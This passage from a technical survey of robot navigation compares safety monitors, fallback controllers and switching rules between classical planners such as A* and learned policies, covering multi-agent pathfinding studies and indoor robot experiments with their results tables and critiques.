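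On the physical robot, a prediction of one control period was far too short. The team repeated the steering faults on circular tracks and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table shows the robot's largest distance from the path on any track.

| Prediction time | Slower fallback only | Faster fallback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
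| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The model left out effects such as wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead compensates for them by triggering the switch earlier, but the team found the right length by trial and error, so the original proof does not cover it. With a half-second prediction, each fallback stayed within the limit when used alone, but the two together exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. The violations happened when the faster controller took over during a recovery, since every extra switch relies on the model being right in one more state.

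The curvature estimate involves a similar compromise. Fitting a curve to only a few path points makes the estimate sensitive to noise, which causes false alarms. The team used more points on the real robot, which smooths out the noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the monitor can miss a danger.

Jäger and colleagues also used the system to supervise a network trained to drive by imitation. Predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the monitor intervened three times in three runs on an urban track, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The three runs demonstrate the system but are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

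### When the monitor and the fallback share a fault

Switching does not help if the monitor and the fallback use the same faulty perception. When the laser does not detect the glass door, the stopping test passes. Even if something else triggered a switch, A* would plan a route through the glass. In terms of the proof, the robot's real state is not recoverable even though the monitor's estimated state is.

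In the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the network, the monitor and the fallback all use the same three laser distances. The team kept the camera out of the safety functions because lighting and perspective can mislead it, while a laser measures distance directly. This design protects the rover from a bad network, but not from an obstacle that the laser misses.

A perception system can help by reporting when its confidence is low. Crenshaw worked on a laboratory system in which an overhead camera located model cars, which sometimes collided. Her redesigned vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and included its confidence in each position, so that cars could stop when their positions were doubtful. Confidence reports don't help with the glass door, where the laser returns a clear reading and nothing suggests that it is wrong.

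Another approach is to prove which obstacles a detector will find. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Synergistic Simplex, gives a self-driving car a second obstacle detector that uses a classical algorithm on laser data. This detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee limits how fast the vehicle may drive. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find a box 12 centimetres high only within one metre. The delivery robot, with its reaction time of 0.2 seconds, would have to keep below about 1.15 m/s to stop for that box.

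A safety detector that is completely separate from the network is cautious because it can't tell whether an obstacle is in the car's lane or the next one. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the detector use some of the network's results. To decide which ones are acceptable, they draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how a fault in one function can spread to another.

The safety layer must not use anything that the network's obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared preprocessing step. A fault in a shared component could mislead both detectors at once, which is the shared-failure objection. The safety layer can use lane detection, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection takes the other's output as input. If only the network's obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still has correct lanes and its own obstacle detector, so the original guarantee still holds.

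Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by making the network ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs per system. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and always stopped with either safety system. When it was in the next lane, Perception Simplex braked so readily that the car finished only one run, while with Synergistic Simplex it finished seven. Synergistic Simplex released the accelerator for most of these obstacles instead of braking to a halt.

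Before braking, the safety layer can also send its findings to the network so that it can produce a new plan. The network in the driving simulator could not accept this input, so the team tested this feature with a different planner in another simulator. The car finished 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its own lane.

The extra information has a price when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's planner fail, f₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both faults are present, the probability of failure is f₁ with Perception Simplex and

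$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither system guarantees safety in this case. But the increase depends on the values. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 20% to 56%, compared with 92% for the network alone.

How often the two faults occur together is therefore crucial. In the experiments, a single network produced both results from the same camera and laser data. They count as independent in the graph because neither feeds into the other, but a dirty lens could still spoil both. The study assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles, so it answers the objection for faults in the obstacle-detection software but not for faults in the sensors. To detect the glass door, the delivery robot needs a sensor that works on a different physical principle,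 such as ultrasound, which glass reflects.

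## Robot fleets on a grid: A* replanning combined with a learned policy

A monitor that supervises a single delivery robot can treat everything else in the building as an obstacle, but fifty robots sharing the building can block one another even when every planner works as designed. Multi-agent pathfinding is the task of finding collision-free routes for a whole group of robots. In its standard form, the robots stand on the cells of a grid, and at each time step every robot either moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell, and two adjacent robots may not swap places.

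A central computer with the map and every robot's goal can plan for the whole group, but finding an optimal joint plan soon becomes impractical as the group grows. In *When to Switch*, Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2023) studied a harder version with no central computer. Each robot observes only the 11 × 11 patch of cells around it, including the positions of any robots there. It has its own goal but no information about the other robots' goals, and the robots cannot communicate. The team built a classical planner and a learned policy for this problem, then tested three rules for switching between them.

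### RePlan, line by line

The classical planner, RePlan, runs separately on every robot and repeats the same short program at every step:

1. Add the walls now in view to the remembered map. Cells that the robot has never seen count as free.
2. Run A* from the robot's cell to its goal. For this search, the cells of all visible robots count as blocked.
3. If A* finds a route, choose its first move.
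4. If A* finds none, choose a greedy move, one that brings the robot closer to the goal.
5. If the chosen move leads to a cell that the robot occupied within the last two steps, wait instead with probability 0.5.

Each search stops after 10,000 expansions, the smallest limit that did not worsen the results. The test maps have only 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, but a search can continue past map edges the robot has not seen when other robots block the only way to the goal.

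RePlan keeps other robots out of its permanent map, so it avoids the phantom walls that crippled simple A* replanning in the same group's tests with moving obstacles. Its main difficulty is that all the robots run the same program. Suppose two robots are on an open floor, with robot A at (2,2) heading right to (5,2) and robot B at (3,2) heading left to (0,2). Each blocks the other's straight route. If both detour through the row above, they move together to (2,3) and (3,3), where they block each other again. The lower row now looks free, so both step back down. Without line 5 they would repeat this forever, much as two robots using plain velocity obstacles keep swerving and returning.

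With line 5, each robot detects that the step down leads to the cell it has just left, and then waits or moves with equal probability. If exactly one of them waits, which happens half the time, they end up in different rows and drive past each other. Otherwise they are still face to face and choose again. They need two tries on average to separate, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten is about one in a thousand.

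The coin toss also makes this A* planner non-deterministic, so faults are harder to reproduce. Simply removing the randomness would bring the oscillation back, because two robots running the same deterministic program would mirror each other's moves when their positions are symmetric.

Skrynnik and colleagues tested how much lines 4 and 5 contribute, using grids with 30% of the cells blocked at random. With both lines removed, the planner did poorly even with 50 robots. Adding only the greedy move did not help. Adding only the loop check, which is not part of A*, greatly improved the results. Using both brought a smaller further gain, which raised the share of individual robots that arrived but hardly changed the share of runs in which all of them did.

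A coin toss cannot resolve every meeting. If two robots meet in a passage one cell wide and there is no other route, A* fails for both and the greedy move directs each robot toward the other, so neither backs out, as also happens with velocity obstacles.

### EPOM, the learned policy

The learned policy, EPOM (Evolving Policy Optimization with Memory), is a neural network that chooses among the same five actions. The team trained it without demonstrations from an expert planner, using proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method also used for the sprinkler field. Its input is a 15 × 15 patch that combines the robot's current view with walls it has seen before, along with the positions of the robot and the goal. A recurrent layer, which passes a summary of past observations from one step to the next, gives the policy a longer memory. EPOM did much worse when the team reset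 this memory at every step.

The robot receives a reward for reaching its goal and loses 0.0001 points at every step, plus another 0.0002 for a move that leads to a collision. Even if the goal were worth only one point, it would take 5,000 collision penalties to cancel the reward. Delay probably affects what the network learns more than the collision penalty does. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so for a robot 100 steps from a one-point goal, a wasted step reduces the discounted reward by about 0.0037 points, roughly 18 times the collision penalty.

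Training always used 64 robots on the map and ran for a billion steps, which took about eight hours on one graphics card. The team trained several copies of the network with different settings and replaced the weaker ones during training. To favour cooperative behaviour, it judged the copies by how often all the robots reached their goals.

### Three switching rules

In all three combinations, RePlan and EPOM each receive every observation and output an action. The switching rule determines which action the robot carries out.

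The heuristic switch uses RePlan by default and EPOM whenever the robot detects more than six others, because RePlan sometimes did worse than EPOM in dense traffic.

The assistant switch also starts with RePlan, but uses EPOM only when A* finds no route or the loop check detects a loop. It needs no threshold for the amount of traffic.

The learned switch uses two further networks. One estimates the total future reward V if RePlan steers until the end of the run, and the other estimates the same for EPOM. For an observation o, the rule is

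$$\text{use RePlan if } V_{\text{RePlan}}(o) > V_{\text{EPOM}}(o), \text{ otherwise EPOM.}$$

The chosen controller keeps control for at least 50 steps. The team found that shorter holds gave worse results and longer ones gave no improvement. The estimates do not quite match how the switch uses them, since each assumes that one controller will steer to the end, while the switch may choose a different one after 50 steps.

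### What switching achieved

The team collected 239 maps: 74 from the video game StarCraft, 35 from Warcraft III, 30 of real city streets, 50 mazes and 50 with randomly blocked cells. It held out 20% of them for testing. On each test map it placed 50 to 300 robots, in increments of 50, with 100 different sets of starts and goals for each number of robots. A run succeeded only if every robot reached its goal within 512 steps.

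This is a strict measure. If each of 300 robots independently had a 99% chance of arriving, all 300 would arrive in only 5% of runs. The table gives success rates by map type.

| Controller | Mazes | Random | StarCraft | Streets | Warcraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePlan | 92.4% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 87.1% | 55.5% | 69.7% |
| EPOM | 80.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% | 52.9% | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Heuristic switch | 97.2% | 74.0% | 43.7% | 78.2% | 43.7% | 66.9% |
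| Assistant switch | 97.4% | 77.8% | 67.1% | 95.1% | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Learned switch | 99.4% | 75.4% | 55.2% | 94.2% | 83.8% | 77.9% |

EPOM alone did worse than RePlan on every type of map. It probably scored low on StarCraft maps because it had trouble finding routes. Those maps consist of separate regions joined by narrow passages, often with large obstacles in the middle, and a 15 × 15 patch is little help to a robot that has to make a long detour.

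The heuristic switch did worse overall than RePlan alone, although it could use both controllers. It beat RePlan on mazes and random maps, where EPOM trailed RePlan by 12 to 14 points, but did worse on the other three map types, where EPOM trailed by 20 to 36. The rule switches to EPOM in a crowd, whether or not RePlan is having trouble. For example, it switches when eight robots cross a wide street together in the same direction, because each sees seven others, but not when two robots are stuck face to face in a corridor. The rule therefore produces many false alarms and many misses. A false alarm hands control to EPOM, which is worse at reaching distant goals, so false alarms do the most harm on maps where EPOM is weakest.

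The team may have made this worse by tuning the threshold on EPOM's training maps, where EPOM was probably stronger than on new ones. The 2.8-point loss comes from nearly 29,000 runs per controller, but on only about 48 maps, so a different set of maps could shrink or reverse it. The pattern across map types is more convincing than the average, even though the identical 43.73% reported for StarCraft and Warcraft may be a copying error.

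### The learned policy as the fallback

In the best of the three combinations, the classical planner drives and the learned policy is the fallback, the reverse of their roles in a Simplex architecture. EPOM succeeded in only 46% of runs on its own, yet adding it to RePlan cut the share of failed runs from 30.3% to 18.3%. From recordings of the runs, the team found that EPOM was better than RePlan at coordinating robots in confined areas but worse at making rapid progress towards a goal. The assistant switch uses EPOM mostly for what it does well. A fallback's value therefore depends on how it performs in the situations that cause the main controller to fail, and its average score is a poor guide to that.

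The loop check also keeps control from returning to A* too early. If EPOM backs a robot one cell out of a narrow passage, A* may find on the next step that the shortest route leads straight back in. The robot has just left that cell, so the check fires again and EPOM stays in control. This has the effect of hysteresis without a second threshold or a timer.

The learned switch chooses between controllers using a finer measure, but it performed worse on average than the assistant switch, trailing it by 12 points on StarCraft maps. One likely reason is inaccuracy in its estimates, whose mean squared error rose from about 0.015 in training to about 0.035 in validation. Another is the 50-step hold, which can leave a robot with the wrong controller for a tenth of the run. The learned switch used EPOM for about half of all actions. The assistant switch used it less overall, but more often as the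 number of robots grew.

The team also compared the switches with two learned planners of the time, PRIMAL2 and PICO, letting the robot with the higher priority take a contested cell. On 20 × 20 grids with 30% of the cells blocked, PRIMAL2 and PICO solved only about half the tasks with eight robots, while all three switches solved more than 80% with 64 robots. PRIMAL2's developers had trained it for mazes, so a test in mazes was fairer to it. In mazes with 500 robots, PRIMAL2 and the learned switch, which had trained with at most 300, succeeded in about half the runs, and the assistant switch succeeded in more than 80%. Cooperative A*, a centralized planner that knows the whole map and plans for one robot after another, solved every maze. Much of the difficulty therefore came from what the robots could not see or communicate to each other.

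### A warehouse where nobody stops

In a warehouse, a robot that delivers one parcel immediately gets another job. Skrynnik and colleagues simulated this on a map of 159 × 61 cells with up to 600 robots, and measured deliveries per step over 1,000 steps. RePlan did poorly, while EPOM came close to the assistant switch and beat it at some fleet sizes.

This nearly reverses the earlier ranking. In the first test, each robot disappeared on reaching its goal, so traffic thinned out during the run, and the whole run failed if one robot couldn't find its way. In the warehouse, traffic never thins out, and a lost robot misses only its own deliveries. EPOM is good at keeping a crowd moving but weaker at finding the way, so the warehouse measure favors it. An engineer choosing the main controller and the fallback would have to test them on the actual job.

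The assistant switch even ran faster as the number of robots rose. The team attributes this to RePlan soon failing to find a path or detecting a loop in a crowd, then passing control to the faster network.

### What a success leaves out

When two robots in the main test choose the same cell, the simulator leaves both where they are. Skrynnik and colleagues justify this by saying that real robots also stay where they are after bumping into each other. They got similar results when they let one of the two robots, chosen at random, go ahead. Under either rule a collision only delays the robots slightly, so the success rate measures whether they finish, not whether they are physically safe.

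A later study counted collisions and found that runs could succeed despite having many of them. Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, tested a learned policy called LC-MAPF under the same stay-put rule. With 128 robots on a warehouse map, all 128 test runs succeeded, with an average of 227 collisions each. With 192 robots, 93.8% of runs succeeded, and the average rose to 1,175 collisions in at most 128 steps. In a real building, each collision would require an incident report.

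A network without any guarantee can serve as the fallback here because the simulator blocks every dangerous move, so the worst EPOM can do is waste steps. The delivery robot has no such protection, so it would need a stopping test underneath both controllers. Each time that test halted one robot, the fleet's moves would no longer be synchronized.

The paper also acknowledges that its robots always know exactly where they are, that the walls never move, and that none of RePlan, EPOM or the switches is guaranteed to bring every robot to its goal. The main task is also easier because robots disappear at their goals. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that robots which have to stay at their goals are harder for learned policies, since a parked robot can block those that come later.

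### Learned multi-agent pathfinding since then

The scores in *When to Switch* are now out of date, and the same researchers have since moved from switching between a planner and a learned policy to dividing the work between them. In *Learn to Follow* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), a classical planner computes each robot's path, with a term that steers it away from congestion, and a trained network follows the path and avoids the other robots. On continuous delivery tasks, the system achieved higher throughput than competing learned methods and ran ten times faster than a leading search-based planner. In *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2024), the same group had each robot simulate possible futures before it moved, with a neural network guiding the simulation.

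Veerapaneni and colleagues criticised the usual way of handling collisions, which is to freeze the robots involved. A frozen robot can block a third one, and if the network proposes the same moves again, all of them stay stuck. In their alternative, a fast classical algorithm called PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) makes the final decision on every move. The network ranks the cells each robot could move to, and the robot with the highest priority picks its first choice. If another robot is standing there, that robot inherits the priority and must find a cell to move to. If it cannot, the first robot tries its next choice. The resulting moves are always collision-free on the grid, because in the worst case every robot waits.

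PIBT acts as a fallback planner that takes over when a proposed move would cause a collision. It does not guarantee that the robots reach their goals, so Veerapaneni and colleagues placed it inside LaCAM, which searches over the positions of the entire group and will eventually find a solution if there is one. They also found that PIBT worked much better when it ordered each robot's possible moves at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, than when it always put the most likely move first. RePlan used a coin toss to add randomness for the same reason.

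Until late 2025, the best classical planners were still ahead of learned ones. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) wrote that learned methods lagged significantly behind search in every respect, including the number of robots they could handle. Their own system, LaGAT, guides LaCAM with a network. After extra training on the map in question, it found better solutions than pure search in crowded settings. If a robot away from its goal returns to an earlier position with the same neighbours around it, LaGAT goes back to that point in the search and replaces the network's preferences for that robot with PIBT's ordinary ones.

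In 2026 a learned policy overtook search on one large benchmark. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) begins with two robots that have to swap ends of a narrow corridor with one side cell. At one point, one robot must go while the other waits. Three earlier networks, trained on this corridor, chose a valid combination only about half the time. The robots had exchanged messages, but each drew its final action separately, so the odds were the same as for RePlan's coin toss. The new system, DMM, lets neighbouring robots exchange and revise their intended moves before any of them acts. It made valid choices 94.8% of the time with four rounds of revision and 99.9% with twelve.

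The team then ran DMM on 1,600 tasks from a standard collection, with 32 to 8,000 robots depending on the map.

| Method | Type | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DMM, larger version | Learned, with PIBT shield | 1,598 |
| DMM, smaller version | Learned, with PIBT shield | 1,593 |
| HMAGAT | Learned, with PIBT shield | 1,576 |
| LG-LaCAM | Search | 1,569 |
| LaGAT | Search guided by a network | 1,543 |
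| MAPF-LNS2 | Search that repairs conflicting paths | 1,411 |

The comparison comes from DMM's developers, and the limits differed between methods. Those that search had ten minutes per task, while the purely learned ones had 5,000 steps. DMM solved 29 more of the 1,600 tasks than LG-LaCAM. Still, this result contradicts the view that learned planners cannot compete with search on success rate. The smaller version of DMM also brought more than a million simulated robots to their goals in mazes. When PIBT ran without a network, about 11% of the robots had not reached their goals when time ran out.

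DMM still uses classical algorithms before and after the network runs. Its input includes shortest-path distances to the goal, which an ordinary graph search computes from the map. At the output, the PIBT shield prevents collisions, and a second check, similar to RePlan's loop detection, blocks any move that would return the whole group to an earlier arrangement. Vyaltsev and colleagues acknowledge that the network itself does not rule out collisions and may still need an outside mechanism. In their large tests, this mechanism needed every robot's position, which makes the complete system centralized. The robots in *When to Switch* had no map and no contact with one another, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, and DMM does not solve the earlier problem.

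A shield can also harm the policy it protects. In the tests of LC-MAPF, the PIBT shield improved most learned planners, but MAPF-GPT did worse with it in mazes with few robots. MAPF-GPT takes its own past actions as input, and Vyaltsev and colleagues think it probably did worse because the shield's corrections produced histories unlike any in its training data. Any fallback that hands control back to a network with a memory could have this effect. *When to Switch* had looked for the same problem in EPOM's recurrent layer and found no lasting damage.

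*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) describes a fleet controller that needs no neural network while the robots are running. An automated search wrote the controller's program in about 42 hours, at a cost of roughly $700 in generated text. The program chooses its planning method by traffic density. On crowded maps it coordinates the robots one step at a time, and elsewhere it replans for groups of robots over several steps. The heuristic switch was also based on density, but it switched to a controller that was often worse.

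There is much less evidence from physical robots. LC-MAPF was run on three small two-wheeled robots in a maze of 30-centimetre tiles, with a map taken from the simulation and a central system that shared all positions. To stay in step, all the robots turned to face the right way before each move, then drove forward together. The Nav2 software on each robot would normally have steered around the other robots and disrupted the joint plan, so they were deleted from its local obstacle map and collision avoidance was left to the network. The robots reached their goals, but if one had stalled between two tiles, the local planner of the robot behind would not have braked for it.

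## Indoor robots that switch between a classical planner and a trained one

The fleet robots in *When to Switch* always received an exact map of the cells around them. A single robot in a real building has to build its map from noisy sensors, and a mistake can cause a collision instead of a wasted step. Research groups in France, the United States and Israel tested switching between planners on real indoor robots in papers from 2023 and 2024, but disagreed about which planner is the safe one.

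### Naver Labs Europe, 2023: a trained switch

In *Learning whom to trust in navigation*, Dey, Sadek and colleagues (2023) gave a robot the distance and direction to a goal in an unfamiliar building, but no map. At each step, the robot could drive 25 centimetres forward, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 500 steps or fewer.

The neural planner turns colour and depth images from a camera into one of these four actions. Like EPOM, it has a recurrent layer that serves as its memory. The team trained it by reinforcement learning in computer models of scanned buildings. The reward is the progress towards the goal, minus 0.01 per step, plus 2.5 for arriving. Collisions have no separate penalty and only slow the robot down.

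The classical planner projects each depth image onto the floor, marks the occupied cells and merges the result with its earlier map. It then plans with the fast marching method instead of A*, though fast marching depends on the map just as much. Fast marching calculates how long a wave starting at the goal would take to reach each free cell, and the robot moves in the direction in which this time falls fastest. If a cell is three columns and four rows from the goal, A* on a four-connected grid calculates a distance of 7. Fast marching comes close to the straight-line distance of 5 because its wave can cross cells at any angle.

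A second network, the switch, receives the camera image, the direction and distance to the goal, and its own previous choice. It outputs d = 1 for the neural planner or d = 0 for the classical one, so that the robot's action is

$$a_t = d_t\,a_t^{\text{neural}} + (1-d_t)\,a_t^{\text{classical}}.$$

The team trained the switch by reinforcement learning too, with the same reward.

Both planners run at every step, although the robot carries out only one planner's action. The classical planner has to keep adding to its map, and the neural planner has to keep its memory up to date. If the neural planner paused while the classical planner steered the robot into another room, its memory would still describe the previous room. The software therefore feeds the neural planner every image and every executed action, including those chosen by the classical planner.

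For this to work, both planners must use the same four actions, and the network must handle actions that it did not rate most probable. Training prepared it for this, because the program sampled each action from the network's probabilities. The classical planner's actions still follow a different pattern from those in training, but Dey and colleagues chose to ignore this difference.

The team trained the neural planner in 72 buildings and the switch in 14 others, then tested the system in 14 more. A network usually performs better in the buildings it was trained in than in others. If the switch had been trained in the same buildings as the neural planner, the planner would have been unusually reliable there, and the switch would have learned to choose it too often. The team had used the switch's buildings to settle the neural planner's design, so the separation was incomplete, but they judged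 this risk to be small.

### What the trained switch added

The study reports success rates and SPL (success weighted by path length). For N episodes,

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)},$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path and p the length of the path the robot took. A success by a path twice as long as necessary counts half. The table gives SPL as a percentage.

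| Controller | Success in simulation | SPL in simulation | Success on the robot | SPL on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 78.7% | 72.2 | 4 of 12 | 27.2 |
| Neural planner | 89.2% | 75.9 | 12 of 12 | 58.6 |
| Random switching | 88.9% | 73.8 | no test | no test |
| Trained switch | 90.6% | 75.6 | 12 of 12 | 72.5 |

In simulation, the robot reached the goal in 14 more of the 994 test episodes with the trained switch than with the neural planner alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, and SPL was slightly lower with the switch.

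Random switching scored 88.9%. If mixing the planners had no effect of its own, it should have scored about 84%, the average of the two. Each planner can probably free the robot from places where the other gets stuck, much as RePlan's coin toss does. Choosing the planner well instead of at random added another 1.8 points, only a little more than the ±1.4 that the paper gives for random switching.

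Dey and colleagues also tried to find out what the switch had learned. Adding a perfect map to the camera image barely raised its success rate, from 90.6% to 90.9%. With the map alone it reached 89.0%, about the same as random switching. Its choices in individual episodes look sensible. It mostly used the neural planner to explore at the start and to get through narrow passages, and the classical planner towards the end, when the way to the goal was clearer.

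In rare cases, the system got lost and began to explore frantically. The team suspects that a few actions by the classical planner had made the neural planner's memory unstable. If so, the difference they chose to ignore in training occasionally matters.

### Why the classical planner failed in the office

In tests on the real robot in an office building with thick carpets and large windows, the classical planner reached the goal in only a third of the episodes. Carpets and windows both disturb depth cameras, and the planner is sensitive to this. In simulation, adding noise to the depth images cut its success rate from 87.9% to 78.7%, while the neural planner lost about three percentage points at most.

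The software made the noise worse by merging its maps with max pooling, in which each cell keeps the highest occupancy value that any image has given it. A false obstacle therefore never disappears. If a free cell has a 1% chance of looking occupied in any one image, it has a 63% chance of ending up blocked after a hundred images. A map that weighs all the readings against each other would leave the cell free.

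Dey and colleagues knew of better mapping software but kept the simple method because the better software was hard to run inside the simulator, and they wanted the map to work the same way in training and in the office. The robot carried a laser scanner but used it only to find its position. The 33% is therefore a fair measure of this camera-based planner, but it is little evidence of how well a fallback would perform when planning on a good laser map.

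The planner also treated every unobserved cell as free, so it could send the robot into dead ends, which was a problem with a limit of 500 steps. Turning round takes 18 steps, and the robot then has to drive all the way back. The neural planner works from the camera image, which can show that a room has no second door long before the map does. In the four episodes where the classical planner reached the goal, its SPL was 81.6, the highest of the three, though these were probably the easy episodes.

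An intermediate option is to let the planner cross unseen cells with a penalty. One A* planner compared in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) used an extra penalty of 100. If an ordinary cell counts as 1, such a planner will take a long detour across known floor before it tries an unexplored shortcut.

Twelve episodes are enough to show that the classical planner, with 4 successes, was worse here than the neural one, with 12. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur about once in a thousand experiments. The other two planners each succeeded in all 12 runs, but that is too few to show that either is reliable. We can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above 78%, which is about the classical planner's success rate in simulation.

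The gain in SPL from 58.6 to 72.5 is the best evidence for the switch, but it is uncertain. The paper reports only averages, and three long detours by the neural planner, each lowering its episode's score by 56 points, would account for the whole gap. The team also did not test random switching on the robot, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the trained choice and how much from having two planners.

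### Nokia Bell Labs, 2024: a rule about the path ahead

A trained switch can itself fail in unfamiliar places, so Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose a fixed rule instead in *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation*. Their robot, at Nokia Bell Labs in New Jersey, had a map of the test area, and a graph search supplied the route. The rule switched only the local planner, and the classical option was the dynamic window approach.

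The dynamic window approach moves the robot smoothly and keeps it on the route, but it rates each candidate velocity by a single arc. Getting round an obstacle usually takes three arcs: one away from the obstacle, one back past it and one to line up with the route again. With 100 candidates per arc, the planner would have to score a million sequences to find the best one. Looking further ahead along a single arc does not help, since the robot would never follow that arc to its end. The robot may therefore swing back and forth in front of the obstacle without getting past it.

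The learned planner, SACPlanner, takes as input an image showing the obstacles and the next point on the route, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. Reinforcement learning has trained it to choose a next move that tends to work well, without searching through sequences of moves. Because it reacts only to the current situation, it drives slowly and jerkily, even across an empty floor.

Both planners run all the time, and the software passes on the command of one of them. The rule works as follows:

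1. Pick eight points along the route on the local map and join them with straight lines.
2. If an obstacle touches any of these lines, record the path as blocked, otherwise as clear.
3. If the last three records all read "blocked", use SACPlanner. Otherwise use the dynamic window approach.

Requiring three records in a row keeps a single noisy scan from triggering a switch. The robot plans five times a second, so if it also checks the path at that rate, the third record comes 0.4 seconds after the first. At its average speed of about 0.4 m/s, the robot covers about 16 centimetres in that time. The delivery robot would cover 40 centimetres at 1 m/s.

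The rule returns control much faster because it needs only one clear record, which is the reverse of the usual hysteresis. If the check misses a real obstacle in one scan out of ten, it produces three blocked records in a row only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the planner that is worse at avoiding obstacles steers towards the obstacle.

The rule also doesn't account for where obstacles are going, so a pedestrian approaching from the side triggers the switch only after reaching the path. At 1.5 m/s, someone 1.5 metres from the path reaches it in one second, and SACPlanner takes over at least 0.4 seconds after that. A velocity obstacle would have shown the collision from the start.

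### What the 26% gain measures

The team ran each planner ten times in three situations. The table gives the average time and the share of runs with a collision.

| Situation | Dynamic window approach | SACPlanner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow doorway and a 180-degree turn, no obstacle | 21.8 s, 50% | 37.2 s, 0% | 21.1 s, 0% |
| Cardboard figure placed on the route | 30.7 s, 100% | 28.5 s, 0% | 23.6 s, 0% |
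| Pedestrian walking quickly towards the robot | 27.5 s, 100% | 33.1 s, 0% | 27.1 s, 0% |

Sharma and colleagues report that, averaged over the three situations, the hybrid cut navigation time by 26% and path length by 18% compared with SACPlanner alone. Much of the time saved came from the first situation, where nothing unexpected was in the way and the hybrid was 43% faster. With an obstacle or a pedestrian, it was 17% to 18% faster. The hybrid's main advantage over the dynamic window approach is that it didn't crash.

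Thirty runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 10%. The learned planner, SACPlanner, also had no collisions in thirty runs on its own, so the experiment does not show that switching made the robot safer. A fourth test, in which a pedestrian crossed the route, had only three runs per planner.

The first row of the table is odd because the hybrid never collided in ten runs. If the path was clear, it should have used the dynamic window approach throughout and collided about as often as that planner did alone. SACPlanner must have taken over at some point. Perhaps the straight lines between the route points cut across the corner of the doorway, so the check recorded a blocked path just where the classical planner had difficulty. The paper does not discuss this, and drawing the path more accurately might remove the benefit.

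The test conditions largely explain why the dynamic window approach, which has a good record elsewhere, had a collision rate of 100%. The team switched off global replanning to study the local planner alone. In a normal set-up, the global planner would soon have found a way round the cardboard figure. The robot's laser scanner also cannot detect obstacles at very short range, so when the classical planner brought the robot close to one, it disappeared from the scan and the robot drove into it. When the team added a short-range sensor, the collisions stopped, but the robot got stuck instead.

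### Ben-Gurion University, 2024: a policy guided by a classical planner

Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, used the dynamic window approach as a teacher. Their policy turns a map of the surrounding six by six metres, the current velocity and the next point on the route into a speed and a turning rate. It trained for about six hours in a simulated hospital with moving people. Before the training began, the program filled the store of practice examples with runs by the dynamic window approach. Then the program adjusted the policy π to minimise

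$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\,\lVert \pi(s)-\pi_{\text{DWA}}(s)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here s is the robot's situation and Q is a second network's estimate of the total reward to come. The first term favours commands with a high estimated reward, and the second favours commands close to those of the classical planner. With λ = 1, the policy can depart from the planner's commands where the estimated reward for doing so is sufficiently higher.

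In simulated tests of about 40 episodes per method, the policy trained with a teacher needed 226 steps per episode, compared with 296 for a policy trained without one. But it still came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle far more often than its teacher, so the team added a supervisor that can take control from it.

The supervisor falls back on pure pursuit, a simpler method than the dynamic window approach that the training might suggest. Pure pursuit drives the robot at a fixed 0.5 m/s, steering along an arc towards a point 30 centimetres further along a route planned by a variant of A*.

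The supervisor switches to the fallback when the nearest obstacle is closer than a certain radius. Two fuzzy rules make this radius big when the robot's speed is high and small when it is low. In fuzzy logic, these conditions can be partly true. "High" is fully true at 1.5 m/s and "low" at 0 m/s, while "big" centres on 1.3 metres and "small" on 0. At 0.75 m/s both rules could apply equally, which would give a radius about halfway between 0 and 1.3 metres.

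Each statement becomes less true away from these centres, at an adjustable rate. A genetic algorithm chose these rates by trying 16 candidate settings, keeping and varying the best ones, and repeating this for 16 generations. The aims were to switch rarely and to keep the robot at least 30 centimetres from obstacles. During this search, the program added random errors to the policy's commands to expose the supervisor to more mistakes than the policy would normally make.

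### Why the supervisor came second

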